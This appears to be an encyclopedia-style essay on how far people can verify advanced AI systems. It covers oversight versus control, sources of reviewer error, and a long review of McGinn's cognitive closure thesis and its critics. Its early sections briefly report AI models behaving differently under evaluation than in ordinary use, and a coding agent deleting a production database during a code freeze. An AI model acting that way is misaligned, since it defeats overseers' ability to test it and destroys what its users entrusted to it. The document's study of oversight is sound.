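# Limits of human ability to verify advanced AI systems

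## What verifying an AI system involves and where it can fail

Verifying an AI system means establishing that its output, action or disposition is what it should be, without relying on the system's own claims. An overseer is a person or group that is responsible for this checking and can reject or correct what the system does. Examples include engineers who approve code written by a language model, radiologists who review a program's reading of a scan, and public bodies that examine a model before its release. Overseers sometimes accept wrong answers or miss harmful actions, and they can misjudge what a system will do once people start to use it.

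The amount of AI-generated work that needs checking has grown quickly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. How well people can check work at that rate depends on their mental ability, their time and tools, and what any checker could find out. These limits need different remedies. For example, hiring more staff helps reviewers who are short of time, but not those who would miss the error even if they had a year to look for it.

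Verification overlaps with evaluation, since most verification of a model relies on measurements of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, treats evaluation as measuring what a model does and verification as checking whether claims about the model are true. Under this distinction, capability tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) are forms of evaluation, while audits and certification are forms of verification.

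### Outputs, actions and systems

Verifying an AI system can involve checking its output, its actions or the system itself. If a company asks an AI system to fix a fault in its payment software, a reviewer can check the repaired code and what the system did while fixing it, including which files it opened and which commands it ran. Checking the system itself means asking whether it would plant a weakness in the code if it had the chance. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing another.

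An overseer can often judge an AI system's output, such as an answer, a program or a proof, without knowing how the system produced it. A programmer can run the program, and a proof checker such as Lean automatically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Other outputs are harder to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts older systems, which gave an overseer a single prediction or risk score to assess, with language models, whose long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to compare them with.

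Checking a system's course of action became a pressing concern with AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. An agent can deliver a satisfactory product and still do damage along the way. Mitchell and colleagues list silent file deletion and unauthorized payments among the risks, and they argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch such errors. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person can set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, watch the run, intervene in it, inspect the result or investigate an incident afterwards. Since few people can read everything an agent does, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) focuses on identifying the consequential decisions in a software agent's work that a user should verify. Its test material includes missing requirements and substitutions that changed the code's meaning.

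Errors can also accumulate over long runs. Li and colleagues assume that each step is right with probability at least p if all earlier steps were right, so a run of L steps is entirely right with probability at least p^L. At p = 0.95, this lower bound is 51% for 13 steps and 0.6% for 100. A designer who wants to guarantee at least an even chance of no errors between checks can therefore allow at most 13 steps between them. In the same model, however, a single check after 100 steps that repairs 99% of faulty states leaves at most about a 1% risk of failure, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to check more often. The reason to do so is that some actions cannot be undone. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on code changes. A check at the end of the run would come too late to prevent this.

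Checking the system itself means finding out what it can do and what it tends to do, including in situations nobody has tried. An overseer observes some of its behaviour and has to infer the rest. Checking a thousand outputs and finding them sound gives good evidence about those outputs but weaker evidence about later ones, particularly those produced under different conditions. The inference is even less reliable when the system can detect a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes situational awareness, a model's ability to access and use information about itself or its setting, which allows it to produce different outputs under evaluation and in ordinary use. Leading models have begun to show this reliably in experiments.

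### Oversight and control

Oversight is broader than verification because it includes acting on the results of a check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, a radiologist who corrects one report is exercising oversight, and so is a developer who notices over several months that a model's accuracy is falling and retrains it.

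Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define oversight more narrowly by separating it from control, and use "supervision" for the pair. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during the system's operation, as a programmed limit on an infusion pump's dose does. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against repeating them. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some control to act through. For example, an alarm that warns of an anomaly can prevent harm only if a person or mechanism can then stop the machine.

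The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but is one of the system's controls if they are treated as a single system. This choice affects how a company documents and manages the arrangement, but the inspector has to recognize a defective product either way. Manheim and Homewood therefore treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight.

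Effective oversight requires more than detecting errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Only epistemic access, the ability to know what is going on, concerns verification directly. If a junior employee spots a dangerous error but nobody heeds the objection, oversight has failed even though the employee verified the output correctly.

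### Four sources of failure

A limit of cognition comes from how human minds work and would remain even with ample time, training and access. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions, and they still look unequal after a person has measured them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, may be another such limit.

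A limit of circumstances comes from the overseer's time, workload, training, incentives, authority or access to information. A shop manager who signs forty timesheets in the last ten minutes of the day will pass some false ones, but would catch them with a free evening and the shift records. Even a patient expert can miss errors without access to the right information. Li and colleagues point out that an entry in a bibliography looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Being cleverer would not help someone who had only the page, but an average reader with a library catalogue could check the entry in a minute. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist.

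Verification is limited by tools when they are faulty or missing. A cook whose thermometer reads ten degrees too high will take the chicken out too early, however carefully he reads the dial. When people check software, their automatic tests may leave out the function that is broken. Checking the AI system itself may require a method of reading a model's internal workings that nobody has yet developed.

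Some limits on verification apply to any finite mind or machine, however powerful. No number of tosses can prove that a coin is exactly fair, because it could always have a bias too small to show up in those tosses. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Li and colleagues use that result to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a certain broad class, whether the system will keep its goal forever.

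These labels identify the source of a failure, but its remedy may lie elsewhere. People can settle the question of the two lines with a ruler, even though their eyesight is no better. A limit of the unaided mind therefore need not hinder verification if a suitable instrument is available.

### Changing one condition at a time

It is often unclear from a failure alone what caused it. A reviewer who approved a faulty program may have been tired, untrained or badly equipped, or the fault may have been one that no person could see. An experimenter can test this by changing the same reviewer's time, training, access or tools and checking whether the error goes away. Because reviewers remember what they have already read, the experimenter gives them new programs of similar difficulty or compares groups of similar people.

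Take a reviewer who receives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. That leaves 50 wrong outputs and 855 right ones, so 50 of the 905 accepted outputs are wrong, or 5.5%. In general, if b is the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, then

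wrong share of accepted outputs = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

If the same reviewer also has a suite of automatic tests, the catch rate might rise from 50% to 90% with no change in mistaken rejections. Ten of the 865 accepted outputs would then be wrong, or 1.2%. At least 40 of the original 50 misses came from a lack of tools, in the sense that adding a tool was enough to remove them. If the reviewer had first been given ten times the reading time and had still accepted the same 50 wrong outputs, then a lack of time was not the cause, and a manager who responded to the misses by lengthening the review would have wasted money.

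Such a comparison should include both the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of right outputs rejected. A reviewer who rejects nine outputs in ten at random catches 90% of the wrong ones, but he also rejects 810 of the 900 right ones, and 10% of the 100 outputs he accepts are wrong, the same share as before the review. The comparison should also account for the starting share of errors. If half of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the original reviewer, with the same skill, would accept 725 outputs, of which 250, or 34%, would be wrong. A fall in the number of accepted errors may therefore mean only that the AI system has improved.

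Manheim and Homewood observe that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure, and that further review helps only with fallibility. In the example, a second reviewer of equal skill whose lapses are independent of the first one's would catch half of the remaining 50 errors and reduce the share that is wrong to about 3%. If the first reviewer missed those 50 for lack of some piece of knowledge, adding more reviewers who also lack it would catch none of them.

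When people still miss an error under every condition tried, it helps to try a different checker. If a machine finds errors that well-equipped people keep missing, the errors are detectable, and the reason people miss them may lie in the human mind.

One of the test's two weaknesses is that causes interact. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, made this point about human decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly informed calculator of economic theory with an agent who has only the information and computing capacity that organisms possess in their real environments. *Invariants of Human Behavior* (Simon, 1990) compares the two influences on behavior, the structure of the task environment and the actor's capacities, to the blades of a pair of scissors. It makes little sense to ask which blade did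 the cutting. Simon also described an ant on a beach, whose winding path reflects the pebbles and puddles in its way more than any complexity in the ant. An observer who saw only the path would wrongly attribute its complexity to the ant's mind.

Suppose a reviewer has two minutes for each program and does not know the programming language. Giving him an hour per program may not help if he still cannot read the code, and teaching him the language may not help if he still has only two minutes. Doing both might raise his catch rate from 50% to 90%. An experimenter who tested each change only separately would conclude that neither time nor training was the problem, and would wrongly attribute the failures to the reviewer's mental limits. Testing conditions in combination avoids this error but requires many more tests, since improving or leaving alone each of time, training, access and tools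 gives 16 combinations to compare.

The other weakness is that an experiment can show that an error is removable, but not that no remedy exists. If the error stays, the experimenter has ruled out only the remedies tried, in the amounts tried. Patience and training did not reveal the moons of Jupiter, for example, but the telescope did. The claim that nothing could ever help needs either a proof that covers every possible checker or an argument about the human mind, such as the one for cognitive closure. Cognitive closure is Colin McGinn's term for a mind's inability in principle to form the concepts needed to grasp some property or theory.

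## The cognitive closure thesis and its critics

The cognitive closure thesis holds that humans can never understand some true theories because of the way human minds form concepts. Its best-known defence is by the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, and that people can never find out what this property is. His argument does not discuss AI.

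### Definition and origins

McGinn defines a type of mind M as closed to a property P when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". It is closed to a theory T when those procedures cannot lead to an understanding of T. Because the definition concerns types of mind, one person's failure to follow relativity theory is not evidence of closure if other people can follow it. Closure does not make a property less real. McGinn compares such properties to the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum, which exist whether or not a given species can perceive or think about them. Being unable to perceive something is a different and weaker limitation, since people cannot see ultraviolet light but do have a concept of it.

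McGinn took the idea of built-in mental limits from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve even if they have not yet done so, from mysteries, which they could never solve (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). His reasons are biological. He says that the properties of the mind that let people acquire one type of language also make other possible languages unlearnable (quoted in Demircioglu, 2016, *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*). He suggests that, more generally, whatever makes people good at some mental tasks may make them poor at others.

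Fodor called such limits epistemic boundedness. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of McGinn's collected essays, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) writes that Fodor also believed people are born with every concept they can ever express. Humans could then never acquire a concept they weren't born with. Dennett remarks that, on this view, Aristotle already had the concept of an aeroplane but never used it.

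McGinn's other main source is Thomas Nagel, who argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be properties people can never grasp. Nagel had earlier used bats, which navigate by echolocation, as an example to argue that people cannot know what another creature's experience is like. McGinn considers Nagel more optimistic than himself, because Nagel thought someone might devise an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences in terms that do not depend on having had them. McGinn replies that even a successful description of this kind would not explain how the subjective side of experience depends on the brain.

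### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn starts from the idea that minds, like bodies, are biological products that differ in what they can do. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason why humans at their present stage of evolution should be able to grasp everything. He offers this only as a reason to think closure is possible, and he calls the long failure to explain consciousness suggestive but inconclusive.

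The monkey does not know that it is missing anything, but McGinn also imagines a mind that does. Every idea in this mind is a copy of some sense impression, which is how the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume believed human minds work. It could have no concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could still notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. But it could not tell whether the link was necessary or accidental, because that depends on how molecules behave. The explanation is ordinary physics, but it would remain a permanent mystery to this mind. McGinn thinks that people are in the same position with consciousness. He admits that John Locke, who made a similar claim about the science of matter in the seventeenth century, now appears to have been wrong. Locke assumed that people's ideas of matter could not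 go far beyond what they perceive, but later physicists formed ideas that did.

McGinn calls the property that explains consciousness P. He argues that P must exist because brain states plainly cause conscious states, and he finds it implausible that they do so by miracle or without explanation. People make the same assumption about life when they suppose that it arose from inorganic matter by some natural process. McGinn then considers introspection and the study of the brain as ways of finding P.

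Introspection is a person's direct awareness of their own conscious states. Through it, people are acquainted with pain or the look of yellow, but not with how either depends on the brain, and McGinn sees no prospect that closer attention would change this. He also argues that nobody could have a general theory of how brains produce experience. Someone with such a theory would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and to understand that, they would have to know what the experience is like. But people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, just as a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red. If sound, this argument rules out only a theory that covers every conscious creature, and it might not rule out a theory of human consciousness alone.

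McGinn thinks that studying the brain fails for a different reason. The senses present objects in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, and he can think of no arrangement of such objects that would let us understand why experience exists. He invites readers to imagine seeing a feature of the brain that would remove the puzzle and predicts that they will not be able to. Scientists often infer things they cannot see, but he suggests that they form theoretical concepts by analogy with things they observe. They arrive at the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of much smaller objects of the same general kind as those they can see. Concepts derived this way from observing the brain would still be spatial. He argues that a less restricted method of inference would not help either, because it introduces only what the data require, and physical data about the brain have physical explanations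 that do not involve consciousness.

The last step is the easiest to challenge. Neuroscientists compare physical data, such as brain scans, with what people report about their experience, so their theories already have to explain consciousness. McGinn believes that no concept drawn from either the physical or the experiential side could ever bridge the gap between them. That claim covers every concept people might ever form, but he supports it mainly by pointing to how unintelligible the link now appears. Dennett counted seven uses of "seem" in two pages of the argument, each introducing a claim that he thought needed independent support.

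Dennett also thinks scientists already have the kind of concepts required. In the same collection, McGinn describes a hidden level, neither physical nor experiential, at which an explanation of consciousness would have to operate. Dennett thinks this is an excellent description of the software level at which cognitive scientists explain how the mind processes information. Fodor, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, was more sympathetic to McGinn on this point. He thought computation might explain how a brain can reason, but that this success made the connection between reasoning and consciousness more obscure.

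McGinn distinguishes relative closure, in which minds of another kind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, in which no possible mind could. Elementary arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos only in the relative sense. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, because he can just about imagine a mind that found the problem easy and formed all its concepts without perception or introspection, somewhat as people think about numbers. In his view, greater intelligence of the human sort would not help, because the difficulty lies in the type of problem and not in its size. He suspects that the missing theory is simpler than many theories people already understand.

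As Vlerick and Boudry summarize, McGinn proposed a more general account of human understanding in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), called Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings, or CALM. He conjectured that people understand a thing by identifying its basic elements and the laws under which they combine. A watchmaker understands a watch by knowing its wheels and springs and how each moves the next. McGinn argued that conscious states are not products of brain components in this sense, and that the self, free will and meaning also resist the method. The conjecture would explain why such different problems have baffled philosophers for so long. Another possible explanation, according to Vlerick and Boudry, is that some of the questions rest on a mistake. For example, the question of how an eternal soul enters a mortal body has no answer if there are no such souls.

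### Three conditions for closure

Vlerick and Boudry identify three conditions that are individually necessary and together sufficient for cognitive closure. The inaccessibility must have a cognitive source, hold in principle, and be complete. These conditions exclude most of what people ordinarily mean when they call something unknowable.

Some limits on knowledge do not meet the first condition, because the obstacle does not lie in anyone's way of thinking. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe because of their position in space and time, and an extraterrestrial with a far better mind would do no better from the same place. If some natural processes are truly random, no mind, however capable, could predict their outcomes with certainty. Similarly, the reader without a library catalogue has every concept needed to check a citation and lacks only a record.

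Closure must hold in principle, so it does not cover things that remain unknown only because people lack the time, money or interest to find them out. No one will ever know how many leaves fell in a particular forest last autumn, but a team could have counted them. Closure also does not cover questions that people have yet to answer. Dennett notes that the physicist Richard Feynman used to say that nobody understands quantum mechanics, but did not claim that nobody ever would.

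A property is completely inaccessible only if people cannot produce any true theory or description of it. A subject is not closed if people can learn even part of it, or can learn it only with enormous labour. Quantum mechanics is not closed either, if it is broadly true, because physicists can write down its equations and predict how particles behave, however strange they find the theory. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence shows at most a similar lack of intuitive understanding, which they call psychological closure, and not the representational closure that his thesis needs.

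McGinn's own examples do not always meet the three conditions. In *Letter from Robert K*, an exchange on his blog, McGinn (2026) asked a sceptical reader whether dogs will ever understand logarithms and whether people will ever know how many dinosaurs there were. The first is a plausible case of closure, but the second is not, because people know what a dinosaur is and how to count, and lack only the evidence, which has disappeared.

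### Questions without understandable answers

Dennett agrees that some phenomena may always be beyond human understanding, but he objects to how McGinn concludes that consciousness is one of them. Among other complaints, he says McGinn ignores how far people extend their brains with writing, computers and other tools.

Language is the most important of these tools for Dennett. Chomsky and Fodor both emphasize that a speaker can in principle understand an infinite number of sentences. Dennett asks why these should not include the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1996), he imagines a library of all possible books, one of which must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. But even that book might not explain consciousness adequately. A reader can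 parse a sentence without having the concepts behind its words, as often happens with a textbook on an unfamiliar subject. A teacher can usually supply those concepts by building on ones the reader already has. McGinn claims that humans cannot reach the concept of P in this way, and if he is right, no arrangement of English words would supply it.

Dennett also rejects the comparison with monkeys. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it is not baffled, because it cannot understand the question either. People are baffled by consciousness, and McGinn states the questions about it quite clearly. Dennett says that to make his case, McGinn should produce an actual creature that definitely understands some question but definitely cannot understand the answer. The Humean mind fits this description, but McGinn made it up. Young children also fit it for a while, but they grow out of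 it. Dennett considers McGinn's remaining cases, the blind man and the bat, to be assumptions made without argument.

Uriah Kriegel went further in "The New Mysterianism and the Thesis of Cognitive Closure" (2003) and argued that there could be no such creature. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, sets out his reasoning, which comes from the logic of questions. What makes a question the question it is, on this account, is the set of its possible answers. "Does John love Mary?" has two, that he does and that he does not, and someone who could understand neither would not understand the question. A person who asks what John weighs need not know his weight but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and that "yes" would not. Kriegel applies the same principle to problems and their solutions:

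1. To understand a question, one must understand its possible answers.
2. If human minds are closed to an answer, nobody can understand it.
3. Therefore nobody can understand a question that has this answer among its possible answers.

If this is right, McGinn cannot consistently say both that people understand the problem of consciousness and that its solution is closed to them. Kriegel allows that people may never make the discovery that would explain consciousness, but this would be an empirical failure rather than a consequence of the concepts they can form.

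Step 1 is plausible if it means only that one must know what sort of thing would count as an answer, and the example of John's weight supports no more than this. But step 3 follows only if one must be able to understand every possible answer, which is much harder to believe. In *Human Cognitive Closure and Mysterianism*, Demircioglu (2017) replies to Kriegel with counterexamples to this stronger claim, and Bevandić recounts them. A child can ask where something is, although some possible answers would require the theory of relativity. Someone who knows only the numbers up to ten can still understand a question about John's weight. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red without being able to understand the answer.

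The child and the person with ten numbers could both learn more, so their cases refute Kriegel's principle but are not examples of cognitive closure. The colour-blind person is closer to an example of permanent closure, but Dennett would not accept it because he denies that the character of another person's experience is unknowable in principle.

Demircioglu has two further replies to Kriegel. The first is that McGinn says what kind of solution he has in mind, a natural explanation no more remarkable than the account of how the liver produces bile. If knowing what would count as a solution is enough to understand a problem, then on McGinn's view people understand this one. The second is that if people do not fully understand the problem, closure might be the reason, since people who lacked the right concepts of the brain and of consciousness could neither solve it nor state it properly. McGinn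 remarked in 1989 on how hard the problem is to formulate.

People can ask about something even if they have no adequate concept of it. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn (2021) suggests that a person can refer to bat experience because bats are part of people's surroundings and affect them causally, even though nobody has a concept of what the experience is like. Demircioglu similarly argues in *On an Argument from Analogy* that any way of picking out a property is enough to ask about it. Someone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has asked a question about space-time, even if they know nothing else about it.

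The same paper defends the analogy with animals. Demircioglu distinguishes linguistic closure, which comes from being unable to understand the relevant questions, from non-linguistic closure, which does not. Rats may be closed to trigonometry because they cannot pose its problems. But a colour-blind animal is not closed to redness because it lacks questions about it, and an animal with a keen nose does not need questions to distinguish smells. Since some animal closure has nothing to do with language, having language does not show that people are free of closure. Demircioglu compares this with Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century argument that other planets might support life because they resemble the Earth in some respects. Such an argument can make a possibility worth taking seriously but cannot prove it.

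This answers Dennett and Kriegel on whether closure is possible at all. But the clearest examples of non-linguistic closure are limits of perception, and people have often found good theories of what they cannot perceive. The analogy is therefore better evidence that people cannot imagine some experiences than that some scientific theories are closed to them, which is the kind of closure McGinn proposes.

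Demircioglu does not accept that thesis either. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, discusses another of Demircioglu's papers, which argues that the reasons McGinn gives for closure contradict McGinn's belief that a natural explanation exists. Işıkgil finds no contradiction. But Işıkgil (2016), in *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism*, had already raised a different difficulty. If P is not a spatial property, someone would have to explain how it relates to the spatial brain, which is much the same problem P was supposed to solve.

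### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the possibility of cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. Part of his case rests on the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People can follow the same elementary steps and hand over to machines whatever is too long or too fast for them. If a supposedly superior mind is a physical system, its thinking is also computation, so its advantage over people could only be in speed and memory. In Deutsch's view, claiming that such a mind could understand what people never could, even with the help of machines, amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

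However, a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk with unlimited patience could work through every multiplication a language model uses to produce a sentence and still not know why it produced that sentence. Deutsch would agree, since he holds that explanations come from conjecture and criticism. But then the theory of computation does not establish his conclusion. It shows that people can reproduce the steps of any computation, whereas McGinn doubts that they can form every concept. In a footnote to his 1989 paper, McGinn rejects the idea that a creature that can have any concept at all can have every concept, citing the experiences of bats as a counterexample.

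Fodor helped to inspire the closure thesis, but he is close to Deutsch on one point. He says that the only substantive notion of explanation people have is explanation for them, and he wonders how an explanation that only God could understand differs from no explanation at all. McGinn answers such doubts by saying that reality is not limited to what human minds can grasp.

History does not settle the dispute. Fodor observes that pessimists extrapolate from an unbroken record of failure, while optimists recall problems that looked hopeless until somebody had a good idea. Bevandić, more modestly than Deutsch, proposes that people are limited by their current concepts and that work on another problem may supply the missing ones. This has happened often enough to make any particular claim of closure doubtful, but it does not show that every such limit will be overcome. Even if Deutsch is right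 that people are universal explainers, his conclusion assumes enough time and memory, and an overseer who must approve a program within a few hours may still miss a fault.

### Closure and AI systems

McGinn's argument does not carry over directly to AI systems, because it concerns the gap between brains and conscious experience. Someone who wants to know whether a model would plant a weakness in a company's software is not asking what the model's experience is like, if it has any. A neural network also consists of numbers that combine under known rules, which is the form of explanation that the CALM conjecture says people can grasp. Its size is a serious obstacle to understanding it, but size is not what McGinn means by closure. It remains possible that some AI system has a property that people could not conceive of, for example because it classifies things in a way that corresponds to no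 concept they could form. To establish this for a particular property, someone would have to show that:

- The property exists and the system has it. McGinn could take for granted that there was something to explain, since people are conscious. A phrase such as "the model's true goal" might not refer to anything, and in that case failing to find it would be no sign of closure.
- The obstacle lies in how people form concepts. Secret model weights, random outputs and mathematical limits on every possible checker do not qualify. A machine that could grasp the property would be good evidence that the obstacle is specifically human, provided that people had some way of telling that the machine was right.
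- No amount of time or training would remove the obstacle, and neither would any instrument or assistant, including those that nobody has invented. Vlerick and Boudry require a proof of closure to cover all possible future science. That would take an argument that neither reading the system's internals nor experimenting on its behaviour could ever lead people to the concept.
- People could give no true description of the property, however long, technical or unintuitive.
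- An overseer would need the missing concept in order to do the checking. People can establish that a bat is echolocating without knowing what it is like for the bat, and a colour-blind electrician can sort red wires from green ones with a colour sensor. If some detectable sign reliably accompanied the property, an overseer could check for the sign and reject the system without ever understanding the property itself.

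## Limits of the unaided mind and limits that tools can remove

Under McGinn's definition of closure, a type of mind either can form the concept it needs or cannot. Overseers' difficulties are usually less clear-cut. A reviewer may have a correct description of a program but no feel for how it works, may be able to check it only with a computer, or may progress more slowly every week. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, draw three distinctions that separate such cases. Writing about the future of science, they argue that McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor, whom they call the new mysterians, confuse several kinds of limit, most of which people can push back.

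### Accurate description and intuitive grasp

Representational closure, the kind McGinn's thesis requires, means being unable in principle to produce a true description of some part of the world. Imaginative closure, which Vlerick and Boudry earlier called psychological closure, means being unable in principle to grasp such a description intuitively. Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians may be unable to picture a tesseract, but they can describe it exactly.

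A person can count the corners and edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, by hand. Each corner of an ordinary cube can be labelled with three digits, each 0 or 1, so that an edge joins two corners when their labels differ in exactly one digit. A tesseract needs four digits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Each corner has four neighbours, and each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. If an AI system claimed that a tesseract had 36 edges, a school pupil could show that it was wrong without imagining a fourth dimension.

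Quantum mechanics is a harder case. The theory assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of that result. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two paths, with an amplitude of 1/2 for one and −1/2 for the other. If only one path is open, the particle arrives a quarter of the time. If both are open, the amplitudes add up to zero and the particle never arrives, although everyday reasoning suggests it would arrive more often. A student can do this sum and an experimenter can count the arrivals, though neither may be able to imagine what the particle is doing. According to Boudry and colleagues, physicists don't try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state. They have several mathematical versions of the theory, which all predict the same probabilities.

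Vlerick and Boudry list four combinations of access to a true theory and intuitive grasp of a theory:

- Access and grasp: people have a true theory, or could have one, and can make sense of it.
- Neither: the true theory is out of reach, and people could not grasp it even if someone handed it to them.
- Grasp without access: people understand a theory, but it is false and the true one is out of reach. They say McGinn would put existing theories of consciousness here.
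- Access without grasp: people have a true theory that they cannot make intuitive sense of. Quantum mechanics may be an example.

They accuse McGinn of overlooking that people can have access to a correct theory without intuitively grasping it. In their view, a feeling of understanding is a poor test of whether a theory is true. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy made sense to the people who used it, but it was wrong. A scientist who has no feel for a theory can still judge it correct because it has survived thorough testing, although that judgement may later prove mistaken.

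Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020) defends McGinn in a Turkish paper, *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*. She replies that having an accurate representation does not amount to access. Many homes contain books that set out true scientific theories, and a seven-year-old who has just learned to read could get through a statement of Newton's physics, but nobody would say that the child understood it. Following Jonathan Kvanvig, she holds that understanding a theory requires seeing how its parts explain and support one another. Access without grasp is possible, but it is not what McGinn meant by access, and McGinn's evidence that consciousness baffles people supports closure after all. She also doubts that people have grasp without access, since no existing theory of the mind has removed the puzzlement it was meant to resolve.

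She is right about the child, but a physicist can do much more. Physicists can work out what quantum mechanics predicts for a new experiment, say which assumptions the prediction depends on, and find a mistake in a colleague's calculation. This meets most of Kvanvig's requirement without any mental picture of a particle in two places. Vlerick and Boudry also point out that McGinn himself accepts that people have access to the most counterintuitive theories of modern physics, which would be odd if access required a theory to feel intuitively right. This working command of a theory is what matters for checking, and it takes more than owning the book but less than being able to picture what the theory describes.

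### Bare and extended minds

The second distinction is between a brain on its own and a brain with help. People cannot see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but they have built instruments that convert both into something they can perceive. Boudry and colleagues argue that aids they call "mind extensions" expand thought in a similar way. Writing extends memory, and no scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers. In their account, other people are mind extensions too. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

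Sharing the work this way can miss errors in how the parts fit together. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program produced thruster data in pound-force seconds and another processed it as newton seconds. A specialist checking either program alone could have found its arithmetic correct. A team therefore needs someone to check that the parts work together, as well as people to check each part.

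Mind extensions can also improve intuition. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. The idea that planets circle the sun had once been hard to accept too, and Newton explained it by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Such comparisons are imperfect, and physicists later replaced Rutherford's model, but students still learn from its failures. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust their calculations, but experts often sense a wrong result before they can say why it is wrong.

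People can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones, so Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that human thought differs from animal thought the way a general-purpose computer differs from an adding machine. Their suggestion has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument from computation.

### Hard limits, soft limits and the burden of proof

No amount of effort can overcome a hard limit, whereas a soft limit means that each further step takes steadily more effort. Boudry and colleagues compare a hard limit to hitting a wall and a soft limit to wading into a swamp. The physicist Max Planck expected science to meet a soft limit, with each advance making the next more difficult and requiring a finer division of labour.

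They think that human knowledge is more likely to meet swamps than walls. To show how easily an observer can mistake a swamp for a wall, they imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with middle-sized objects at low speeds and would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. The example shows that biology is a bad guide to what people will work out with new tools. Some problems may still be impossible for people to solve, and today these would look the same as problems that somebody will solve next century.

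Boudry and colleagues conclude from this history that anyone who claims closure must rule out every possible combination of mind extensions, a demand much like the one Vlerick and Boudry had made about future science. To meet it, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the two don't match. But he says people cannot know the nature of consciousness, so by his own theory he cannot have the knowledge he needs. Boudry and colleagues add that they cannot rule out closure either, and that inquiry might one day stop.

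The demand is severe, but mathematicians have met similar ones. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no sequence of steps with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. His proof covers infinitely many constructions without examining each one. It works because the rules define exactly what the two tools can do. Dividing any angle into three becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it. A similar proof about the human mind is hard to imagine because nobody can list the rules for all future extensions of the mind.

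For an overseer, however, the burden of proof falls on the other side. A company must test a drug for side effects with existing methods before selling it, and cannot skip the tests because no one has proved the side effects undetectable. Similarly, the failure of McGinn's argument is no reason to trust a particular AI system, because a tool that might be invented one day cannot check a model already in use.

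### Opacity in computation

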